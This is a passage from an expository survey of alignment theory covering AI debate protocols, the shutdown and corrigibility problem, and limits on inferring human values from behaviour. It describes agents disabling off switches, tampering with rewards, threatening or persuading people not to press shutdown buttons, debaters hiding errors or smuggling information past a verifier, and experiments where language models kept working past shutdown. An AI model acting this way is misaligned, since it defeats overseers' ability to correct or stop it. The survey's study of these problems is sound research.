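Relativization also limits one proposal for aligning AI systems. The proposal addresses scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks too complex for people to check. A company that trains a model to write legal contracts, for example, can't have lawyers read every contract the model produces during training.

### The rules of debate

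Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, and then the two take turns making short statements. The judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

In one example debate, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters consider decisive, not a full list of arguments about the two places.

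A debate can therefore be short even when the full argument is enormous. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are actually 6.

1. Alice has to divide the 7 primes between the two halves of the range, and claims 4 from 0 to 7 and 3 from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the 3.
2. Alice claims 1 prime from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the 2.
3. Alice claims 1 prime from 12 to 13 and 1 from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the claim about 14 and 15.
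4. Alice claims that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 = 3 · 5, and Bob wins.

The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether one number is prime. For numbers of up to 100 bits, 100 rounds are enough, although there are about 10^30 numbers in the range.

Irving and colleagues proved that with optimal play, debates of polynomial length can settle every problem in PSPACE, even if the judge is a polynomial-time program. Any such problem can be written as a statement of the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z ...", followed by a formula. Alice chooses the values that follow "there is", Bob chooses those that follow "for every", and the judge then checks whether the formula holds for those values. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the statement is true. Without a debate, a judge who checks a proposed answer can settle only problems in NP.

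Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies. In practice, debate depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and only experiments can confirm that claim.

### Human judgement as an oracle

The theorem IP = PSPACE implies that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer to a PSPACE problem, without a second debater. But the theorem requires a precise description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore models human judgement as an oracle. Debaters query the oracle by predicting what a person would answer, while the verifier has to ask an actual person.

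Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem "are actually false" once computations can use a black box. More precisely, they are false for some black boxes. Human judgement is one particular black box, and the theorems could hold for it, but a designer who knows nothing about it can't rely on them.

Suppose the computation includes judging whether a contract clause is clear, with the clause encoded as 0s and 1s. In the last step of sum-check, the verifier would have to ask a person about a clause whose first bit is 3. Debate avoids this because the judge evaluates the formula only on 0s and 1s. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE therefore works with every oracle.

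A single prover also faces a more general limit. Suppose the result of a computation is "yes" when an odd number of 1,000 human judgements are "yes". A prover can reverse the result by lying about one judgement, and a verifier who checks ten of them has only a 1% chance of finding the lie. If a second debater can point to the false judgement, the verifier needs to ask a person only one question. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proved that no single-prover protocol with short proofs works for all computations that query a random oracle. This is true even if the protocol is interactive and only has to resist cheating provers with limited computing power.

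Relativization thus ruled out one design, in which a single AI system uses algebraic methods to prove its answers to a human judge. It also led debate researchers to look for protocols that work with every oracle. Competition between debaters does not guarantee that a protocol will work with every oracle. For example, in 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian gave protocols with two competing provers that needed fewer rounds, but these protocols used algebraic techniques that do not relativize.

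### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the example with primes, Bob has to know the correct count for every range. The 2023 protocols are doubly efficient, meaning an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs far less. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

For a computation with T steps, the simplest protocol works as follows:

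1. Alice writes out all T steps, including a prediction of every human judgement.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong.
3. The verifier checks only this step, and asks a person if it is a human judgement.

If Alice's result is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by repeating the computation. The protocol uses cross-examination, which lets the participants question independent copies of a debater. The verifier reads only selected parts of the debate.

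The table gives the resources required, up to constant factors. S is the memory the computation uses, and ℓ is the length of a question to a person.

| Setting | Time for an honest debater | Time for the verifier | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed judgements, no cross-examination | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Fixed judgements, cross-examination | T log T | ℓ log T | constant |
| Varying judgements, cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + ℓ log T | K² |

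The last row allows for people who do not always give the same answer to the same question. K measures how much the result depends on individual judgements. If the probability of a "yes" changes by at most ε on every question, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than Kε. K can be as large as T, but the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below √T.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and predicts that 3/4 of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the verifier asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. The number of raters does not grow with T, but it is about 20 million even for K = 1 with the constants in the published protocol. A more careful analysis could probably reduce this number.

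*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort by how many bits of the debate the judge has to read. A number of bits proportional to log n is enough for any problem that debate can decide.

A more serious limitation is that Alice must write out a complete argument in steps that people could check. An AI system may reach a correct answer using concepts it learned in training, but an argument in terms people understand may be far too long to write out. Recursive debate, as in the example with primes, avoids this problem because Alice expands only the part that Bob disputes.

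### Obfuscated arguments

Recursive debate has a different problem. When Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges in 2020, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate (*Debate update*).

Suppose x is the product of two very large primes and Alice claims that x is prime. A fast test shows Bob that the claim is false but does not reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor x, and no polynomial-time algorithm for that is known.

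Barnes and Christiano constructed such arguments for all the physics questions they studied. They supported a wrong answer with plausible subclaims, each with about an even chance of being true, and then supported those subclaims in the same way. The judge can't simply reject such long arguments, because honest ones can look very similar. A dishonest opponent can always say that an honest argument must contain an error somewhere. To decide correctly, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step.

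They concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, the randomized version of NP. This is an informal argument supported by examples, not a barrier theorem. Relativization doesn't explain the problem either. In the example with factors, the judge only has to divide numbers, and the difficulty comes from Bob's limited computing power.

### Prover-estimator debate

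Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate continues with this subclaim. After the last round, the protocol compares Bob's probability with a human judgement.

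Alice earns rewards by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 1/10 chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, so Bob's probability is off by only 1/10. If Alice does the same in the next round, the error is at most 1/100. An argument with an error that nobody can locate therefore earns Alice very little.

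The protocol works only if Alice can answer every subclaim in at least one way of breaking the problem down, and that breakdown is stable. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and 2/3 of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true, ρ is q.

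If both conditions hold, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. For ρ = 4 and d = 10, this is about one four-millionth of the maximum, which may be too small a signal for training. If the conditions fail, the protocol also rejects correct arguments, but Bob still wins against false ones on average. He needs more computation than Alice by a factor that includes 2^(3q), which is about a billion for q = 10.

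The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined the paper as authors.

### A barrier for black-box judgement

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*). In this protocol, Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument.

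Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when most of the 99 do not. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so if Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of finding an error. If Alice instead claims that exactly 50 papers support the conclusion, one error may be enough to reverse the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules do not allow such a delicate argument.

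Over d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so about ρ^d · log n repetitions make it almost certain that he catches one. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, ρ^d is 64, while the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 parts. Bob can use the same strategy against every Alice, whereas in prover-estimator debate his winning strategy may depend on hers.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only as a black box. Their proof gives the verifier an honest Bob and the full structure of the argument. Suppose Bob and the verifier together ask m questions, and that every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then:

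1. Many different sets of human answers would reverse the conclusion if they changed. At least one of these sets is so rarely queried that Bob and the verifier ask about any part of it with probability at most m/ρ^d.
2. Change all the answers in this set. The conclusion is now false.
3. Bob and the verifier notice the change with probability at most m/ρ^d.

For ρ = 4 and d = 10, even 10,000 questions have less than a 1% chance of revealing the change. The bound is consistent with the constant number of human judgements in doubly-efficient debate because it also counts the judgements that Bob predicts.

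This is a barrier theorem for debate. The technique family consists of all protocols that obtain information about human judgement only through questions, and the test world is the changed oracle. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires giving up the black-box assumption, on which all earlier theory of debate relied.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show how much it can help to add assumptions. They criticize debate for assuming that both AI systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful, and they give single-prover protocols for two special cases.

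In the first case, the result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the human answers is wrong. The prover commits to a list of all the answers and proves that they lead to the claimed result. This proof concerns only the written list, so it can use theorems that do not relativize. The verifier then asks people about 2/ε answers chosen at random, which is 200 questions for ε = 1%. If more than 1% of the listed answers are false, the probability that the verifier misses all the false ones is at most 14%.

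In the other case, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any point, as in algebrization. The verifier then needs only one query, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Chen and colleagues suggest that a database could be extended to such a polynomial, but no such extension is known for human judgement.

### Experiments and remaining gaps

In the first experiment on debate, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, an image classifier, received only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater chose them.

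Later experiments used language models and human judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI. All four success rates fell as the AI became stronger.

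The theorems also make strong assumptions about training and human judges. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), developers would have to show that training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game and that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should focus on what AI systems can learn through debate, not only on which problems debate can decide.

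Even a correct verdict leaves debaters some freedom. In doubly-efficient debate with varying judgements, the verifier must accept small errors in Alice's probabilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that Alice can use these errors to pass on information unrelated to the question and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes checking for errors that persist over several rounds, which limits this strategy but requires more work from the verifier.

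## Theorems on agents that accept shutdown

Debate is supposed to help people notice when an AI system is wrong. They then also need to be able to correct the system or switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections. At a minimum, a corrigible agent must

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off,
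- not manipulate or deceive them,
- repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the damage, and
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates other agents.

The problem arises once an agent is capable enough to consider disabling its off switch. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if people shut it down, and there is a 20% chance that they will. Leaving the switch alone gives it an average reward of 0.8 · 10 = 8. If it can disable the switch for a penalty of 1, doing so gives it 9. An agent that maximizes its expected reward will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

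Soares and colleagues studied a simplified version, called the shutdown problem. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. The programmers have one utility function, U_N, for the agent's normal task and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent

1. shuts down when someone presses the button,
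2. has no incentive to prevent this,
3. has no incentive to press the button itself or get others to press it,
4. creates other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands, and
5. otherwise pursues its normal task.

### Paying an agent for shutting down

A designer could give the agent a fixed reward c for shutting down. In the example, leaving the button alone is then worth 8 + 0.2c. If c is below 5, the agent still does better by disabling the button. If it can also press the button itself at a loss of 1, it will do so when c is above 11.25, because c − 1 is then more than 8 + 0.2c. Any reward between 5 and 11.25 therefore works. But if the agent loses only 0.1 by disabling or pressing the button, the reward must lie between 9.5 and 10.125.

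Soares and colleagues proved two general results about agents that are compensated for being shut down. If the compensation is low enough, an agent will give something up to make shutdown less likely, and if it is high enough, an agent will give something up to make shutdown more likely. An agent that wants to be shut down but cannot reach the shutdown button might cause harm to get people to press it. The right amount of compensation also changes over time. If the agent finds a way to earn 1,000, compensation of 10 is no longer enough.

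Stuart Armstrong's method, utility indifference, therefore calculates the payment separately for each action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a],

where E is the expected value. In the example, the agent gets 10 for shutting down if it has left the button alone. Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and disabling it 9. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent never pays anything, however little, to change the probability of shutdown. Until it learns whether someone has pressed the button, it acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody will.

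This also means the agent won't pay anything to keep shutdown working. Suppose it writes software for construction machines, and a version that obeys shutdown commands costs 0.01 more than one that ignores them. The agent chooses the cheaper version, no matter how much damage the machines could do after someone presses the button.

The agent may also press its own shutdown button to avoid bad news. Suppose it earns 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, when the agent earns 10, so the compensation for shutting down is also 10. The agent builds the arm because it then gets 10 however the coin lands.

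Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem. The machine problem seemed harder because the compensation itself causes it. They also rejected penalties for deception or for blocking the button, since an agent would still have reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover. They suspected no simple combination of U_N and U_S meets all five requirements, but they did not prove it.

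### Which preferences lead to tampering

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved more general theorems, which cover agents whose preferences don't fit any utility function. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. At first, Thornley assumes that these actions affect only the probability of shutdown. If six conditions also hold, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably choose to prevent shutdown, and one that prefers to shut down will reliably choose to cause it. The table gives Thornley's view of what would happen if developers dropped each condition.

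| Condition | Meaning | If developers dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | The agent takes into account what it will choose at the next step | The agent could hardly be useful |
| Better chances | It prefers a higher probability of an outcome it likes more | The agent could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | It is hard to see how this would help |
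| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it | It is hard to see how this would help |
| Option set independence | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available | Utility indifference drops this condition, and has the failures described above |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | It cares about what happens, not about whether it tampered with the button | The agent would dislike tampering, but nobody could be sure that this aversion was general and strong enough |

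Training an agent not to block the button may not be enough to drop the last condition, though that condition looks like the easiest to drop. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it was trained on. It could still build a decoy button, make threats or talk people out of pressing the real one.

An agent with no preference between running and shutting down has no such reason to tamper. Thornley's next theorem shows that this is rare if the agent's preferences are also complete, meaning that whenever it doesn't prefer one of two options, it is exactly indifferent between them. Consider an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one. It must then prefer any long run with more than 2 facts to that short run,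 and that short run to any long run with fewer than 2. Each short run can therefore be as good as at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, at most 6 leave the agent indifferent, and in the other 30 or more it has a reason to prevent or cause shutdown.

A patient agent will give up earlier discoveries to prevent a later shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, and considers shutting down at step 2 no better or worse than discovering nothing then. It will give up 50 facts at step 1 if this prevents a shutdown at step 2 and lets it discover 101 facts. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up. Developers could train impatient agents, but those would be less useful.

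### Giving up complete preferences

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes dropping completeness. The agent would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Thornley compares this to someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley defines an agent as having no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

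Together with some other conditions, this implies that the agent maximizes expected utility but ignores how likely each run length is. If actions X and Y allow the same set of run lengths, it chooses X whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where the sums run over all the possible lengths l. Suppose the agent from the first example can pay 1 to lower the chance of shutdown from 20% to 1%. An ordinary maximizer pays, because 0.99 · 9 − 0.01 · 1 = 8.9 is more than 8. The neutral agent adds the values of a short and a long run without weighting them by probability. Leaving the button alone gives 0 + 10 = 10 and paying gives −1 + 9 = 8, so it leaves the button alone.

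An agent with incomplete preferences can make trades that leave it worse off. For example, it could swap mint ice cream with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, which it likes less than the mint with chips. A capable agent might complete its preferences to avoid such losses. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid them just as well by making a plan and sticking to it.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way. The agents move through a small grid, collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown, which makes the run longer. They play the same grid many times and earn less for choosing the same run length too often. After two long runs, a third long run earns 0.9 times the normal reward and a short run earns about 1.11 times. Because the agents can't remember their earlier choices, they do best by choosing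 between long and short runs at random.

On grids they had not seen, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for choosing evenly between short and long runs. They collected about 75% of the coins available in runs of the length they chose, between 11% and 18% more than conventionally trained agents. A language model trained on text versions of the grids scored 0.96 for even choices and collected all the available coins. A post on the same work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports another test, in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown happens. Without this training, Qwen paid with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with 0.42. Training lowered these figures to 0.30 and 0.23, a large improvement, though a fully neutral agent should not pay at all.

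Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality makes agents worse at their work. Suppose an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and one worth 4 only in a long run. A neutral agent delays shutdown half the time and collects 3 on average instead of 4. If the second coin is worth 100, it averages 51 instead of 100. The agent's usefulness score stays perfect because the score compares each run only with runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues are aware of this but point out that an agent that always preferred the longer run might resist shutdown.

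Thorstad also doubts that the theorems describe the agents we should worry about. Thornley's agent considers only whether it would do better by running or by shutting down, but a person's request to stop is also evidence that something may be about to go badly wrong. An agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason not to tamper after such a request, so it fails the condition that the agent be indifferent to tampering. Thornley replies that nobody could rely on an aversion to tampering. The theorems cannot settle this disagreement because it is about how well training works.

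Thorstad raises a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. The argument starts with a reward function that makes shutting down the best choice in an unfamiliar situation. If the reward for being shut down is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, a patient enough agent does better by staying on. When there are many such states, most reward functions favor staying on. But this makes resistance to shutdown likely only if training is equally likely to produce any of these reward functions, and Thorstad argues that models generalize from similar situations they have seen.

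### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, models the idea that a request to stop is informative. A robot can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot tries to maximize the human's utility but is uncertain how good the action is.

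Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to the action being worth 10 to the human and a 40% probability to it being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows the true value and chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision is worth 6, because the human prevents the bad outcome. In general, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where U is the value of the action, which is never less than the value of acting immediately or switching off.

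The advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability p, waiting is worth 6 − 10p, and the robot does better by acting immediately when p is above 0.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) determines the robot's choice for any beliefs about the action and any kind of human irrationality, and shows that this choice depends on only five statistics.

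A more serious problem arises when the robot's model is wrong. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, it gains nothing by waiting, and even a 1% chance of human error makes acting immediately better by its estimate. If the action is in fact harmful and someone tries to stop it, the robot takes the attempt for a mistake and keeps its estimate. Soares and colleagues had described this kind of failure before the game was published. An agent that maximizes people's inner satisfaction might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better and try to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubts about the goal itself.

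### Provable corrigibility and its limits

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) begins with a negative result about agents that maximize the discounted sum of a single reward. In the environments it considers, shutdown gives a reward of 0 forever, some catastrophic states have positive rewards, and a tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. If genuine rewards are at most 1, the tampered reward is 3, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, then tampering yields a total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while genuine rewards add up to at most 10. The agent therefore tampers with its reward, and it avoids shutdown whenever it expects more than 0 total reward from running.

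Nayebi then constructs a corrigible agent for a version of the off-switch game. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores: for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. If the task score lies between −10 and 10 and the score for irreversible effects is either 0 or −1, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting for approval gives at least 43 − 22 − 21 − 10 = −10, while acting without approval gives at most −43 + 22 + 10 = −11. The agent therefore asks for approval before every action.

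This works however irrational the human is, but the agent must measure all five scores accurately. With the weights above, an error of 0.1 in the total score already raises the theorem's upper limit on the probability of failure to 93%. Larger gaps between the weights would lower that limit. Over several rounds, the weights alone are enough only if each step counts less than a third as much as the one before. For more patient agents, developers must also limit the size of the rewards, so patience makes shutdown harder to guarantee, as in Thornley's theorem.

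The separate scores, which Nayebi presents as the way around the negative result, become a single reward again once they are added up with weights. The construction works because it rewards waiting directly and because no action in this game can replace the rewards. It also requires an upper limit on the task score, since otherwise no finite weight would be large enough. Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026), argue that the utility gap that deters an agent from evading shutdown should be "infinitely larger" than the utilities of its tasks.

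Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead converts a given goal into a corrigible one. In Cullen and colleagues' summary, agents learn to act as if they could reject shutdown requests without penalty, but to accept the requests when they come. An agent that could ignore the shutdown button without penalty has no reason to accept a penalty of 1 for disabling it. Hudson requires the agent to accept updates to any goal at any time, and calls this definition of corrigibility fairly strict. The agent can still do damage before anyone asks it to stop, or prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect.

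Nayebi also proved that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program P, one can build an agent that violates corrigibility if and only if P halts, so a general test would solve Turing's halting problem. The proof still works if the agent and the test can both use an oversight protocol such as debate as an oracle.

Nayebi states that a randomized polynomial-time program can check an agent's behavior over a limited number of steps. Sampling that behavior is enough only if misbehavior is not too rare. For example, an agent could pick a random assignment for a 3-SAT formula and misbehave only if the assignment satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such an agent can ever misbehave is NP-complete.

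### Shutdown requests to current models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and told them partway through that a shutdown was coming. Three of them kept working past the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. According to Thorstad, researchers at DeepMind eliminated this behavior in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding work and gave seven models a tool to check whether a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests in three settings, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on command-line tasks, which rose to 47.5% without the tool. Models gave reasons such as unfinished work and doubts about whether the request was genuine.

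These results are little evidence for or against the theorems, because most of the models that failed to comply continued their task without trying to disable anything. They do show a difficulty that the theorems leave out, which is that an agent should not obey just anyone who tells it to stop. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake requests to stop in files and provided no way to check them, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never stopped.

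### Family, test world and target

The failures of utility indifference are counterexamples to one design. Soares and colleagues suspected that no combination of U_N and U_S can work, but they did not prove it, and such a proof would be a barrier theorem.

Thornley's theorems come closer to a barrier theorem. The technique family consists of all agents whose preferences meet the listed conditions. The counterpart of a test world is a situation in which the agent can influence the shutdown button and is not indifferent to the result. Every agent in the family tampers with the button there if it can do so without giving anything up. However, Thornley argues only informally that useful agents will often be in such situations. An agent that is indifferent to everything meets all the conditions and never tampers, but it is useless, and Thornley does not define usefulness precisely enough to prove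 that all useful agents fail. Still, the theorems led Thornley to look for agents with incomplete preferences, which is the kind of effect Kolokolova hopes barriers will have.

Nayebi's negative result is stated for a precisely defined family and test world, but it depends heavily on the test world's assumptions. The test world fixes the reward for shutdown at 0, which excludes compensation, and assumes that tampering is profitable. The result about checking agents is an impossibility theorem about arbitrary agents, so developers can still build a particular agent that is easy to check.

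Researchers also disagree about what counts as a solution. Thornley requires that agents not try to cause their own shutdown, while Thorstad drops this requirement and asks for compliance only where the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt count the problem as solved if the expected utility for humans is not negative. Nayebi shows that this condition is independent of corrigibility. If an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the human approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent still produces −2. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose agents whose only goal is to shut down and which do useful work to achieve it. Such an agent fails Thornley's definition by design, but it could satisfy Thorstad's.

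## Theorems on inferring what people value

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn from a person's decision only if it knows how good the person is at deciding. The same is true of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from what people do. A reward function assigns a number to every action in every situation, and an AI system can then try to maximize it. Engineers often prefer IRL to having the system copy people, because a system given the goal can outperform the people it learned from and pursue the goal in new situations.

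Most IRL methods assume that people choose the best action, apart from random errors. But people also err systematically, for instance by underestimating how long their plans will take. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what people's behavior reveals about their goals when nobody knows how they err.

### Four explanations of one choice

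Suppose Anna can have cake or fruit for lunch and always takes cake. To explain this, an observer needs a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of Anna's rationality and all of her biases. At least four explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Better lunch for Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
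| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Fruit |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Tempted: overrates cake by 1.5, then takes what seems better | 0 | 1 | Fruit |

The first three explanations are available for any person. Let π(s) be the action the person takes in situation s.

1. Give the action π(s) a reward of 1 in each situation s, and every other action 0. A rational planner then does exactly what the person does.
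2. Reverse the sign of every reward, and let the planner take the action with the lowest reward. The behavior is the same.
3. Let the planner ignore the rewards and always output π. This fits a reward of 0 everywhere, and it also fits every other reward function.

Behavior alone therefore does not constrain the reward function. More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. This ambiguity matters more than the familiar one in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where adding 5 to every reward changes no decision. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, Anna may lose 2, the largest possible loss, when a robot serves her cake. If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to serve it, her average loss may still be 1. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues shows that no strategy can guarantee a loss below half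 the maximum.

This is a barrier theorem that needs no unproven assumption. The technique family is every method that uses only behavior. The test world contains a person who acts exactly like Anna but has the opposite rewards and an anti-rational planner. Every method in the family gives the same answer for both people, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

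An anti-rational Anna seems far-fetched, and scientists usually reject far-fetched explanations in favor of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. They prove that the three explanations above are almost as simple as any explanation can be:

1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that fit the behavior. Suppose their program is 1,000,000 bits long.
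2. A few more instructions apply the planner to the reward function, which produces the policy π.
3. A few more instructions turn π into any of the three explanations.

If the extra instructions take 500 bits, each of the three needs at most 1,000,500 bits, so the correct explanation can be at most 500 bits shorter than any of them. By a similar argument, reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function changes the length of any explanation by only a few bits.

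Both bounds hold only for programming languages in which these instructions are short. One could design a language that encodes the correct explanation as a single 0, but nobody could do this without already knowing it. Including running time in the measure of complexity doesn't remove the problem either.

These bounds, the formal part of the argument, prove less than the paper's title suggests. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves the probability of an explanation. If reversing the signs adds 20 bits, the reversed explanation is about a million times less likely than the original. A few bits can therefore be enough to choose between explanations.

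Choosing the simplest explanation clearly fails only if the correct explanation is much longer than the three simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and support this with informal arguments. A correct explanation has to specify how strong every bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. An explanation that matches such judgments has to contain information that is not in the behavior.

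The conjecture could still be false. If the shortest description of Anna's behavior already includes her values and biases, the correct explanation adds almost no length. The barrier against methods that use behavior and simplicity is therefore conditional, like the natural proofs barrier. But it is less precise than the cryptographic assumption behind natural proofs, because the conjecture concerns "reasonable" explanations, which nobody has defined. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a definition would probably solve the problem.

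### Assumptions about how people err

The barrier does not apply to methods that add assumptions about the planner or the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

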